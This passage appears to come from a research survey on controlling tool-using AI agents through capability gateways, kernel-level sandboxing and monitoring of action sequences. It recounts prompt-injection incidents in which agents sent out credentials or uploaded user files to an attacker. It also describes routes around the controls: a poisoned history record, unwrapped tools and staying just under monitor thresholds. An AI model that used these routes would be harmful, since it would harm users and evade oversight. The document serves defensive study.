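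The gateway reserves the single use before it sends the payment, so two simultaneous calls cannot both go through.

A request may only indicate where to find a value, as in "pay the company named in this bill". The capability can then require the recipient to come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool, and the call fails if that tool has not run in the current session. This stops an attacker who names a different recipient in some other message, but not one who can write the bill. The capability can leave the agent free to choose arguments that carry no authority.

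Li and colleagues removed the argument checks to measure how much they contribute. The attack success rate rose from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B on a benchmark that combines injected text with poisoned memories.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses permissions that expire. People write the policy in advance. When the agent proposes a call, a policy engine checks it and issues a signed token for that agent, session, action and stated purpose. A gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. The paper's sample rule for `send_money` allows one call within 30 seconds, and only if the agent already has permission to check the balance. The rule also rejects a recipient whose name appears only in untrusted content.

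An agent can pass part of this authority to a sub-agent. The new token covers the same action and resource, cannot last longer or allow more calls than the original, and allows fewer further handovers.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 per cent after each refused call. The sample payment rule requires a score of at least 0.8, so under the default settings one refused call stops a new agent from making payments until it has had 79 normal outcomes. An attacker could therefore delay a user's bill payments by provoking a single refusal.

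Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, present IntentCap, which controls which source may fill each part of a permission. In their example, a user selects two PDFs and asks the agent to extract the tables, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue in a named GitHub repository. IntentCap combines four sources:

- **The user's request** supplies the goal, the files, the destination and any approvals.
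- **Workflow instructions** supply the procedure.
- **Tool descriptions** supply the form of the call.
- **The running environment**, including the contents of the PDFs, supplies the values in the tables.

Each source can fill only its own part of the permission, and the combined permission can only narrow what the user authorised. If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, the check fails because that name does not appear in the user's request. The check also fails if the agent mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

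Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. When they treated all four sources as a single trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 94 per cent of the events it should have refused. This is good evidence that separating the sources matters, but they have not yet tested IntentCap against live attacks or attackers who adapt to it.

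### Turning writes into drafts

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that shows an agent only the tools its credential permits. Because a call can satisfy every rule and still be wrong, a request to change something becomes a draft for a person to approve, unless an administrator has switched on automatic execution for a limited time.

Before making a risky change, the agent can request a preview of its impact. The gateway returns a hash of the request and its predicted impact, and blocks the change if either is different at execution. An optional check also blocks it if someone else has edited the target record since the preview. Each request can carry a key, so that a retry returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action.

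OpenPort's permissions belong to the credential and outlast any one task. A follow-up paper, *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), adds an intent certificate, a short-lived record derived only from the user's message. It lists the kinds of action the user asked for, the resources involved and any limits. If the user asks for a new entry for 23.50, the certificate should allow one draft for that amount and exclude an entry for 2,350. The certificate can narrow the credential's permissions but not widen them.

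Zhu and Wang tested the system with three models on tasks based on existing benchmarks. In 24 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the gateway completed no unsafe effects but accepted five unsafe drafts. In a larger set of 198 such trials, it again completed no unsafe effects but accepted 40 unsafe drafts.

Zhu and Wang count an accepted draft as authority because it stays in the system and could be carried out if someone approved it. In 24 of the 40 cases, the agent asked for more than the user wanted and the certificate's limits were missing or weak. In the other 16, a misleading tool description led the agent to ask to create something, and the certificate allowed it. Most of the leftover authority was for the right kind of action with the wrong details, which a hurried reviewer could easily miss.

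The absence of unsafe effects is also weak evidence of how safe the gateway would be if it let ordinary work through. In the larger set, none of the 108 trials with ordinary tasks finished without review. Of these, 36 produced a draft, and most of the rest failed because the agent's calls were malformed.

### When the permissions themselves are wrong

The main objection to this view is that a language model often decides which permissions a task needs, and language models make mistakes. Some designs show this model only the request, so an attacker cannot give it instructions through an email or a web page. But the model can still misread the request and choose permissions that are too broad, which helps an attacker.

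Zhu and Wang's results suggest that such misreadings are common. Their three models identified the kind of action correctly in 73 to 85 per cent of tasks, but the resources in only 18 to 58 per cent. The model that did best on resources also marked 86 per cent of high-risk requests for immediate execution, decisions the gateway had to override.

The designs limit these mistakes in different ways:

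| Design | Who or what sets the permissions | What limits a mistake | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A model writes the plan; people write the policies | The interpreter applies the policies to every plan | A policy is missing or too loose |
| Progent | A model, with optional rules from people | Any widening needs approval | The initial policy is too broad, or the approver is careless |
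| AgentCap | People, in advance | An analyser looks for conflicts and dangerous combinations | People leave an argument unprotected or a source unlabelled |
| IntentCap | A model proposes them | Code checks that each part comes from the right source | The system labels a source wrongly |
| ToolFence | A model, with another model reviewing additions | Trusted tool records override the model's claims, and code checks sensitive values | The reviewing model grants too much |
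| Intent certificates | A model, fixed rules or both | The credential's own permissions set a ceiling, and risky actions need review | The certificate omits a limit |

Progent's solver compares each policy with the previous one, so it cannot detect an initial policy that is too broad. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a related concern, that malicious tool results could loosen the policy through an update. The solver prevents this only if someone refuses the update. In Progent's main tests, which approved every update automatically, a few attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and each update that widened it.

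ToolFence has the same difficulty with permissions added during a task. Without them, it completes 35.8 per cent of tasks under attack instead of 44.3 per cent, with almost no gain in security. But an attacker can spread instructions over several records until a harmful action looks like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may then approve it. On a benchmark of such long attacks, 29.4 per cent succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max.

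Another failure, unrelated to the reviewing model, occurred in a banking task where the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". ToolFence accepted the payment because the number came from the right source, the user. Li and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of checking where values come from.

AgentCap avoids the objection by having people write the policy, but people make mistakes too. Suresh and Gao's analyser found that two rules in one of their own policies conflicted, so the policy could never allow a customer to be deleted. With GPT-4o, about 5 per cent of attacks on one benchmark still succeeded. Some only required the agent to write a particular text, which no check on tool calls would stop. The others used arguments that the policy did not protect or sources that it did not label. Suresh and Gao also found that Progent's model-written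 policies often blocked legitimate calls because the model had not anticipated the calls' arguments.

Lee and Lee propose a compromise in which an agent may draft a policy but only a person can put it into force. They tested 90 edits to a data-sharing agreement, six of which changed only how a field was classified. All six altered what the agreement permitted, but an automatic filter that looked for changes in the policy's text let them all through. The person reviewing a draft therefore needs to see changes to classifications as well as to rules.

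Stricter checks on the model's output can help, but they can also remove useful drafts. Zhu and Wang applied tighter limits to the recorded results of their larger test and found that these would have eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but reduced the useful drafts from 36 to 15.

Even a correct permission restricts only the calls that reach the gateway. When Progent runs as a proxy, it does not intercept calls to the agent's built-in tools that bypass MCP. Programs that the agent starts from a shell also go unchecked.

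## The view that the check belongs at the operating-system boundary

A gateway that checks tool calls cannot check what a script does once the agent has started it, so some researchers put the check in the operating system. A program has to make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, no matter which tool or script started it.

Checking at the operating-system boundary is appealing partly because there are few kinds of thing to control. An agent may have 143 tools, but on the machine they act only on files, processes and network connections. *ClawLess* (2026), a security model for agents, enforces its policies on system calls partly because that interface has become very stable. KAIROS, a system for holding or undoing effects, also works at this boundary. Translating permissions into rules on system calls takes some care, because a single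 permission to read files has to cover several calls, some of them near-duplicates kept for older programs.

Rules that name commands are much harder to finish. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent's list of forbidden commands that grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks while protecting the same two paths. Roy also lists fifteen routes by which the agent could read a protected file. Seven were covered only by the agent's sandbox, in which the operating system limits what shell commands can reach, one only by the command rules, two by both, and five by neither. Roy tried only two of the routes and worked out the rest from documentation and reasoning, so the counts describe one set-up and don't measure how often an agent would get through.

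Operating-system limits also hold when the user has been fooled. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving a malicious prompt to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked routine, but one step told Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. A system that derives permissions from the user's request might well have allowed this, since the request asked for it. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, by keeping the credentials out of reach and blocking the connection.

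### What agents lack compared with an operating system

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that coding agents now do much of an operating system's work without its protections. (Ring 0 is the processor mode in which the kernel runs, with full privileges.) They took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks, such as memory limits and audit logs, and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature. Because they started from the textbooks, they could also record protections that agents lack entirely.

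| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | 11 | Works essentially as it does in an operating system |
| Degraded | 26 | Exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that covers only some paths |
| Missing | 65 | Li and colleagues found no counterpart |
| Mutated | 14 | Exists, but works differently enough that the usual reasoning no longer applies |

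They also list nine problems with no operating-system equivalent. One is that tokens, the units of text a model processes, are both a computing resource and a monetary cost.

Of the 116 verdicts, 84 rest only on analysis of how the agents are designed. Thirteen experiments tested another 25 on three command-line agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Li and colleagues mostly chose to test mechanisms where the documentation left it unclear whether a limit was enforced in code or only requested in the prompt. The experiments examined where each limit applies, who writes the records an agent later relies on, and what tasks and sub-agents inherit. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed what the harness would block whatever the model did. In others, a real model chose the actions.

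The experiments confirmed 16 verdicts, made seven more precise and changed two from missing to degraded. In general, the agents checked access in individual tools, so a limit on one tool did not apply to the others. They also reloaded saved sessions without verifying them, and sub-agents could write wherever their parents could.

The tools differed most in the mode that skips approval prompts. In their ordinary modes, Codex CLI confines shell commands with a kernel sandbox and Claude Code asks the user. All the real-model runs used the same model. Each result applies to one version of a product, so the details will probably change.

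This is a good reason to move checks out of individual tools, but Li and colleagues do not think a sandbox is enough. A sandbox surrounds the whole agent, while many of the missing protections, such as a log that the agent cannot rewrite, belong inside the agent. The kernel can keep an agent from writing outside its own folder, but if the agent saves a stranger's instruction in its memory, the kernel treats that like any other permitted write.

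### ActPlane and rules that depend on earlier events

Ordinary sandboxes decide whether a program may use a resource, without regard to what happened earlier. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system whose rules can also depend on earlier events. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. ActPlane observes process starts and exits, program launches, file opens, reads, writes and deletions, and network connections. When an event breaks a rule, ActPlane can block the operation, kill the process or only notify the agent, and it tells the agent why.

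Suppose a project requires its tests to pass before anyone commits a code change. The ActPlane rule allows a commit only if the test command has finished successfully since the agent last edited a source file.

Other rules track where data goes. When a process reads a file of secrets, ActPlane attaches a label to that process, and the label spreads to any file the process writes and any program it starts. The kernel can then block any labelled process from connecting to an outside address. Because ActPlane labels whole files and processes rather than individual bytes, a process that has read the secrets may be unable to send even a harmless message. Labels also build up during a long session and can start to block ordinary work.

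The agent can add rules for itself and its sub-agents while it works, but it cannot weaken the rules loaded before it started. If an attacker takes control of the agent, those earlier rules still apply.

To find out how many real policies need this kind of enforcement, Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. They found 1,361 policies, meaning statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action:

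- 17 per cent concern only reasoning, communication or style, such as explaining a change before making it.
- 38 per cent depend on what a file contains.
- 29 per cent depend on a single event, such as a command or a connection.
- 16 per cent depend on the order of events or the flow of data between them.

Zheng and colleagues call the last three groups, which total 83 per cent, "system-observable". However, ActPlane does not inspect file contents, so it can enforce only the last two groups, or 45 per cent. The share that needs a kernel check is probably smaller still. For instance, a repository's server can enforce one of their single-event examples, a ban on pushing directly to a project's main branch. The files also consist largely of development conventions, and the proportions might be quite different for a bank's security policies.

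Nearly three quarters of the system-observable policies leave out a detail that a kernel rule needs. For example, an instruction to run the full test suite does not name the command. Zheng and colleagues have an agent read the project and fill in the missing details. With GPT-5.5, the agent wrote rules that compiled for all 607 enforceable policies, at about three cents each. A rule that compiles can still be wrong, and overly broad rules caused most of ActPlane's false alarms in the next test.

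That test used 190 simulated coding sessions. In 114 of them, the agent broke a rule through a direct tool call, a script or something that looked harmless from outside. In the other 76, it followed the rules.

| Check | Violations corrected (of 114) | Permitted sessions handled correctly (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| A model judges each tool call | 44 | 48 |
| Fixed patterns match tool calls | 38 | 48 |
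| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 |

The tool-level checks did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the hidden ones. The kernel engine without explanations, in the fourth row, detected about 75 per cent of violations but has the lowest score. This is because a violation counts as corrected only if the agent then complies, and agents that received a bare refusal usually did not. The test therefore measures guidance as well as protection, so the gap between ActPlane and the tool-level checks does not show the share of harm that ActPlane would prevent.

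A second test comes closer to measuring prevention. Without ActPlane, an agent did something unsafe in 106 of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of those 106. It missed harmful chat messages, harmful file contents and some changes inside separate services, such as a database. It also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that had been safe without it. ActPlane added little overhead, 1.9 per cent for an agent's workload and at most 8.4 per cent for the much heavier job of compiling the Linux kernel.

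### The gate in "Stop Means Stop"

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the loop, the approval prompts and the stop button. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these controls stop an agent's effects in six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan ran small scripted workflows without a model and recorded when each effect happened.

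- Five frameworks can ask for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held up only one branch of the work, and another action in the same step took effect while the person was deciding. A rejection then came too late. CrewAI asks for a review only after the action.
- Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action when a paused run resumed. Three other frameworks did not.
- In all six, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported that the run was cancelled.
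- Timeouts varied. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoided one failure by refusing to attach a timeout to a tool that it could not interrupt.

In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 effects that shared a step with the approval request happened during the pause, while none of the 694 scheduled for later steps or waiting on the approval did. With live models choosing the actions, effects happened during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The problem did not occur on more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time. It may therefore be uncommon in practice, but a person who clicks "reject" cannot tell whether it has occurred in that run.

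Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that has to release each effect before it happens. A wrapper around the tool submits the run's identity, a key for the particular effect and a note of whether it needs approval. The gate then works through these steps in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this effect, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this effect, it refuses.
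4. If the effect needs approval, it holds it until a person decides. Otherwise it releases it.

For example, a framework may restart a step and submit the same refund twice. The key is the same both times, so the second refund fails. If the gate is down, the wrapper refuses everything. In Khan's tests, the gate stopped every violation measured on the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write.

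The gate's decision logic is small enough to meet Anderson's demand for a monitor that people can analyse completely. Khan proved its safety properties for a model of the logic, then compared the running code with the model over 12 million operations and found no differences. Making sure that every effect reaches the gate is harder, and Khan sets out a ladder of ways to do it:

| Rung | What it covers | What stays open |
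|---|---|---|
| Wrapper discipline: developers route each tool through the gate | Every tool they wrap | Any tool they forget |
| Static check: a program scans the code for known effects outside a wrapper | Direct calls to functions on its list | Calls chosen while the program runs, and code inside outside libraries |
| Network isolation: the tool's only reachable network contains the gate | All network traffic from the tool | Files, local messages between programs, and shared memory |
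| Kernel hooks: the kernel refuses connections and network messages to any address except the gate's | Connections and messages over both versions of the internet protocol | Files, local messages between programs, and shared memory |

The first two rungs depend on developers to wrap each tool. If a developer forgets to wrap an email tool, the mail goes out unchecked and the mistake may go unnoticed. With either kernel-enforced rung, the same mistake makes the tool fail the first time somebody uses it. Khan prefers kernel hooks where they are available because they do not require a separate network.

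Khan adds a filter on system calls for the channels that stay open. The filter stopped an unwrapped test tool from writing files, sending local messages and creating shared memory, all of which it could do without the filter. Most tools need to write something, so Landlock, another Linux feature, can permit writes in one working folder. This leaves reads unrestricted, and a flaw in the kernel would defeat any of these measures.

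Khan's isolated tests used scripted agents that needed no outside services. A real tool confined in this way could not contact a payment company directly, so a deployment would presumably need a trusted component to carry out the actions the gate releases.

### Bytes and destinations without purposes

The kernel can detect that a process opened a file or connected to an address, but it cannot directly observe why. Roy's coding agent works on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the program's files contain unpublished or licensed methods. The compiler has to read these files, but the agent must not, because anything the agent reads leaves the machine in its transcript. The agent starts the compiler, and both run under the same user account.

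Roy points out that a kernel can observe only indirect signs of purpose, such as which process opened the file, what started that process and where its output goes. In the five routes that neither control covered, a program the rules already permitted read the file. An administrator could install a kernel policy that distinguishes the compiler from other programs. But compilers quote faulty lines in their error messages, so the output returned to the agent would also have to be filtered.

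The destination of a network connection is a similarly weak guide to its purpose. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, was allowed to connect to Anthropic's own service because it needs that connection to work. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and the agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The network check allowed the upload because Anthropic's service was on its list of permitted destinations. Anthropic now regards such a list as a grant of capabilities, since allowing a site also allows everything the agent can do there.

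The fix required a check that reads the requests, so a proxy inside the agent's virtual machine now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry that machine's own session token. Encryption normally prevents a proxy from reading requests. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the sandbox's built-in proxy decides by host name and by default does not inspect encrypted traffic. It can block a site, but it cannot allow reading from the site while forbidding uploads to it.

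Supporters of tool-level checks emphasize this point. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, accepts that kernel monitoring enforces fixed bans on files and addresses well. It argues, however, that the kernel lacks the context to judge whether an action fits the user's request or whether several actions together break a policy. A system that checks only at the kernel therefore cannot fully meet the specification, which recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop.

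ActPlane weakens the second part of that argument, because it does enforce rules about combinations of events. The first part seems right. A $100 payment to BillPay and one to Mallory may both be encrypted messages to the same payment service, so a kernel rule about destinations can't distinguish them. A gateway can do so by checking the recipient.

### Where the two checks can be combined

Claude Code already uses both permission rules and a sandbox, which Anthropic describes as complementary layers. Permission rules apply to nearly every tool before it runs. The sandbox, which is off by default, applies to shell commands and the programs they start, but not to the built-in file tools, local tool servers or hooks (scripts that the harness runs at set points). Running Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine puts all of these behind one boundary, but this can make monitoring harder.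 Cowork's virtual machine, for example, kept companies' own security software from inspecting what happened inside it.

*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a closer connection, in which a tool-level check produces the kernel's rules. The check examines who the agent is, where its input came from and what the tool has declared it needs. It then produces a list of permitted system calls, which the kernel enforces on the tool and every program it starts. For instance, a tool that converts a report could get one input file, one output folder and no network access. The kernel would refuse its network connections even if the tool were malicious. The list depends on the quality of the check, so the difficulties of deriving permissions from a request remain.

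*AgenticOS* (2026) goes further and proposes that agents no longer get general system calls. It argues that a call such as opening a file is neutral on its own, so the boundary should check whether an effect fits the declared task. The system would create a narrow capability for each declared purpose. The boundary would then take purpose into account, but it would rely on a declaration that may be mistaken or dishonest.

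The two levels can also share evidence without making a joint decision. *AgentSight* (2025) captures the agent's network traffic in readable form and matches it with the system calls that follow, so an investigator can compare what the agent was trying to do with what its programs did.

For the coding agent in the illustrative register, it would make sense to use kernel rules for workspace files and outbound connections, and tool-level rules for payments and messages. The payment rules also constrain scripts, because under the register the agent already has no access to the payment credential.

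## The view that sequences of actions must be monitored, not single calls

Controls on single calls, such as a gateway that refuses a payment to the wrong company or a kernel rule that keeps an agent out of a folder, don't help much when each action is acceptable by itself and the harm comes from the combination. An agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email has all the permissions it needs to leak the records. Microsoft's example is a Slack access token, which is safe for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

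Some researchers therefore want to judge an agent's path, the sequence of actions it takes across its ports. A few of the designs above already take earlier actions into account. ToolFence refuses a second payment when the user asked for only one, and ActPlane can block a process from connecting to the internet after it has read secrets. Path monitoring applies the same idea to all of an agent's ports, and sometimes to all of an organisation's agents together.

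### Policies on paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give this view a formal model. A path is the list of steps an agent has taken on a task. A step can be a call to a language model, a call to a tool or a handover to another agent, and the path records its type, input and output. A policy is then a function of four things:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

- **A** is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner.
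- **P** is the path so far.
- **s** is the step the agent proposes to take next, which has an input but no output yet.
- **Σ** is a record shared across the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

The function returns the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. It has to be deterministic so that an auditor who later enters the same four inputs gets the same probability.

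Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of step. It returns 0 if that type is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. Because it ignores P, it returns the same value whether the agent sends an email before or after reading a confidential file.

Suppose a bank has an information barrier between its advisers, who know about pending mergers, and its traders, who could profit from knowing. An agent has permission to read both sides' files and to send email. Kaptein and colleagues describe a barrier policy that returns 1 if the agent has read data from one side and its next step involves the other. Another of their policies scores each outbound message by the most sensitive data the agent has read. If the merger file has a sensitivity of 4 out of 5, the scores are:

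| Proposed step | Access control | Barrier policy | Outbound-data policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file on a pending merger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the trading desk's positions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Email a summary to a client | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The barrier policy stops the agent when it tries to read the trading desk's file, before it has both sets of information. The policy would not block the email, because the client is on neither side of the barrier. If the bank needs an agent that can read both sides, for example to check compliance, the bank has to replace this policy with one that blocks outbound messages once the agent has read both.

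The reads could also be split between two agents. An adviser's agent might read the merger file and then ask a trader's agent for a summary of the desk's positions. Neither agent's path contains both reads, so the policy has to rely on the shared record. Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work, has built an engine of this kind. Its shared record takes time to update, so it may miss a violation when many agents act at once.

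The model combines the scores of several policies into the probability that the step violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

This formula assumes that the policies are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, which could block a step that none of them would block alone. The scores also have yet to be calibrated as probabilities. The 0.8 in the table, for example, is a severity rating, and nobody has checked whether 80 per cent of such emails are violations. Kaptein and colleagues present no experiments and regard this calibration as the main open problem.

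### Storing a history that the monitor can trust

A monitor rarely needs every step of a path, which can have thousands. It can keep a few values and update them after each step, such as the highest sensitivity level of any data read so far and whether a person has approved the action. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for agents' skills, covers three common kinds of rule: one action must come before another, an obligation must be met before a release, and a certain flow of data must never happen.

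Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has released Dogwood, a language for writing rules that depend on an agent's earlier tool calls. In an example from AWS, an agent may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares arrived within the past hour. Dogwood can also count calls and add up amounts.

Running totals are easy to get wrong when calls overlap. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 limit that requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third.

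Dogwood's history covers one session, so a rule against sending email after reading a confidential file would not stop an agent that read the file in one session and sent the email in another. Microsoft's specification leaves the history to the developer. It defines eight points at which a policy can check an agent, but the software running the agent has to supply the history at each one.

*Sapien* (2026) instead lists the sequences an agent may follow. It allows a call only if the history plus that call forms a valid beginning of an allowed sequence. This blocks unforeseen attacks, but also unforeseen legitimate steps. To block fewer legitimate steps, a policy can leave gaps that the system fills with generated rules while the agent works.

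An attacker may also be able to write to the history. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested path rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injection attacks. One rule flagged a bank transfer if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data. Flagging every transfer caused false alarms in 44 per cent of ordinary banking runs and detected 79.2 per cent of successful attacks. The rule reduced false alarms to 24 per cent and detection to 70.0 per cent. There were only 25 ordinary runs, but a larger set from other models also showed fewer false alarms.

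They then added one line to the text the agent had read, formatted to look like an account record with the attacker as a payee. The rule now accepted 94 per cent of the transfers it had previously flagged. This fell to zero, with no loss of detection, when the rule counted a payee as known only if the name came from a lookup the agent had made. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get past the rule.

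### Tether's labels and proofs

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, combine path rules with the system-call monitoring described in the previous section. In their example, an agent may upload a status report to GitHub but must not upload a company's inventory. It runs three commands:

1. It uploads the report. Tether allows this because the report has the label "public".
2. It copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this too, but the report now takes the inventory's label, "sensitive".
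3. It runs the first command again. Tether refuses, because the file is now sensitive.

The first and third commands are identical, so no rule based on the command alone could distinguish them. Tether's labels, like ActPlane's, follow the data through any number of intermediate files.

To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable copy of the file system, records its system calls and holds its network requests until it has checked them against the policy. It translates the system calls into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading. Each action updates the labels on files, the agent's privilege level and a label for everything the agent has read.

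Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, and proved four properties of it:

- Adding a permissive rule cannot cancel a refusal by another rule.
- No other rule can bypass a policy that the author has marked as required.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A refused action leaves the labels and privileges unchanged.

These properties hold for any policy in the language, including a bad one. Sistla and colleagues also proved that the 24-rule policy in their tests provides seven guarantees for sequences of any length. For example, secret data never leaves the local machine, and an agent that has read untrusted data cannot gain administrator rights. This is an advantage over Dogwood, whose rules about history do not work with the automated analysis available for AWS's older policy language.

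The proofs are about abstract actions, so they depend on Tether translating system calls correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated workflows and an attacking agent. As they fixed the gaps over three versions, the attacker's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero. One gap involved hard links (second names for the same file).

They also replayed recorded runs from two coding benchmarks and compared Tether with Auto Mode, the feature of Claude Code in which a language model reviews each action:

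| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Ordinary runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The comparison favours Tether, because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can model. It leaves out background processes, database queries and attacks that depend on meaning, such as adding malicious code to a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 22 to 28 per cent of runs, depending on the benchmark, cannot be judged without reading their content. They also refined the policy using benchmark runs, so false alarms would probably be more common on new tasks.

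Tether blocked 74 ordinary runs. Of these, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task had not asked for, and an owner might well want to know about those changes. Another 17 were blocked because commands such as a search through every folder opened secret files, whether or not the agent used their contents.

### Observing a step and blocking it

A monitor can follow an agent's path without intervening at every step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) calls observing and evaluating a step "mediation", and blocking or changing it "enforcement". In this architecture, the reasoning plane makes decisions, and the network, identity, endpoint (the machine where the agent runs) and data planes carry them out.

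The reasoning plane observes the agent at seven points: when it forms a plan, retrieves content, selects a tool, fills in the arguments, commits the action and receives the result, and when the system seals the audit record. Tallam argues that the monitor must be present at all of them, even if it rarely intervenes. In the bank example, a monitor that checks only outgoing email has no record of the merger file, so it has no basis for stopping the message.

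The reasoning plane also has milder options than refusing an action. It can pause the action, send it to a person, rewrite it, wait for a condition, reduce the agent's permissions or roll back to an earlier state. For instance, after the bank's agent reads the merger file, the system could withdraw the agent's permission to send external email but let it continue with internal work.

Tallam supports the design with structural arguments, not formal proofs. A partial implementation made decisions in under ten microseconds, but Tallam has not yet tested the full system with a live agent.

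### Signals for each type of port

Path rules need somebody to describe the forbidden combination in advance. Monitoring signals can pick up other problems by comparing a port's use with what is normal. The best signal depends on the port, and each one has a blind spot:

| Type of port | Signal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests and messages | First contact with a new address or recipient | Data sent to a familiar destination, such as an attacker's account on a service the agent already uses |
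| Databases, file stores and outbound connections | Volume: records read or bytes sent, compared with ordinary use | A password, which is only a few bytes, or a leak spread over weeks |
| Any port with a constraint | Refused calls, especially repeated ones | An attack that uses only permitted calls |
| Read-mostly fields, such as a package mirror | Any attempt to write | Information hidden in read requests, for example in the names of the packages |
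| Payments, messages and sub-agents | Activity out of proportion to the task, such as 40 payments when the user asked for one | One payment to the wrong company |

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a commercial service with several signals of this kind. The service raises a high-severity alert when an agent exports a database to storage outside the organisation. It raises a low-severity alert by default when an agent scans a network for open connections. When an agent looks up its own account's permissions, the severity is low if the system allowed the request and high if it refused.

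"Out of proportion to the task" is the hardest signal to define, because the monitor needs an estimate of what the task requires. A team could start with records of similar tasks, but an unusual request will then look suspicious even if the agent handles it correctly. An agent with information about the thresholds could also stay just below them. Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents do not plan their actions to evade the monitor, but they call the assumption fragile.

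### The false-alarm arithmetic

Harmful calls are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents make a million calls a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor detects 99 per cent of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones.

| | Calls | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

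Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Checking them all at two minutes each would take about 337 hours, or a working day for 42 people.

Better detection would hardly help, since catching every harmful call would add only one true alert. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would leave about 100 false alerts, so roughly half of all alerts would be real. Raising the threshold to reach that rate could be worthwhile even if detection fell to 80 per cent. The team would miss 20 harmful calls instead of one, but it could read the 180 remaining alerts.

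Thresholds should also differ between ports. No ordinary task requires an upload to the package mirror, so a single attempt should trigger an alert. New web addresses are common, so an alert might require a second sign, such as the agent having read customer data earlier in the task. If two signals were independent and each had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, only about 100 of a million harmless calls a day would trigger both. The actual number would be higher, because an unusual but harmless task tends to trigger several signals at once.

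Sistla and colleagues acknowledge this problem for Tether, whose error rate is per run. If a company had 10,000 runs a day and ten were attacks, a false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent would mean about 470 runs blocked wrongly and at most ten blocked correctly. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that a new policy at first only log what it would have done, so that a team can measure its false alarms before the policy blocks anything.

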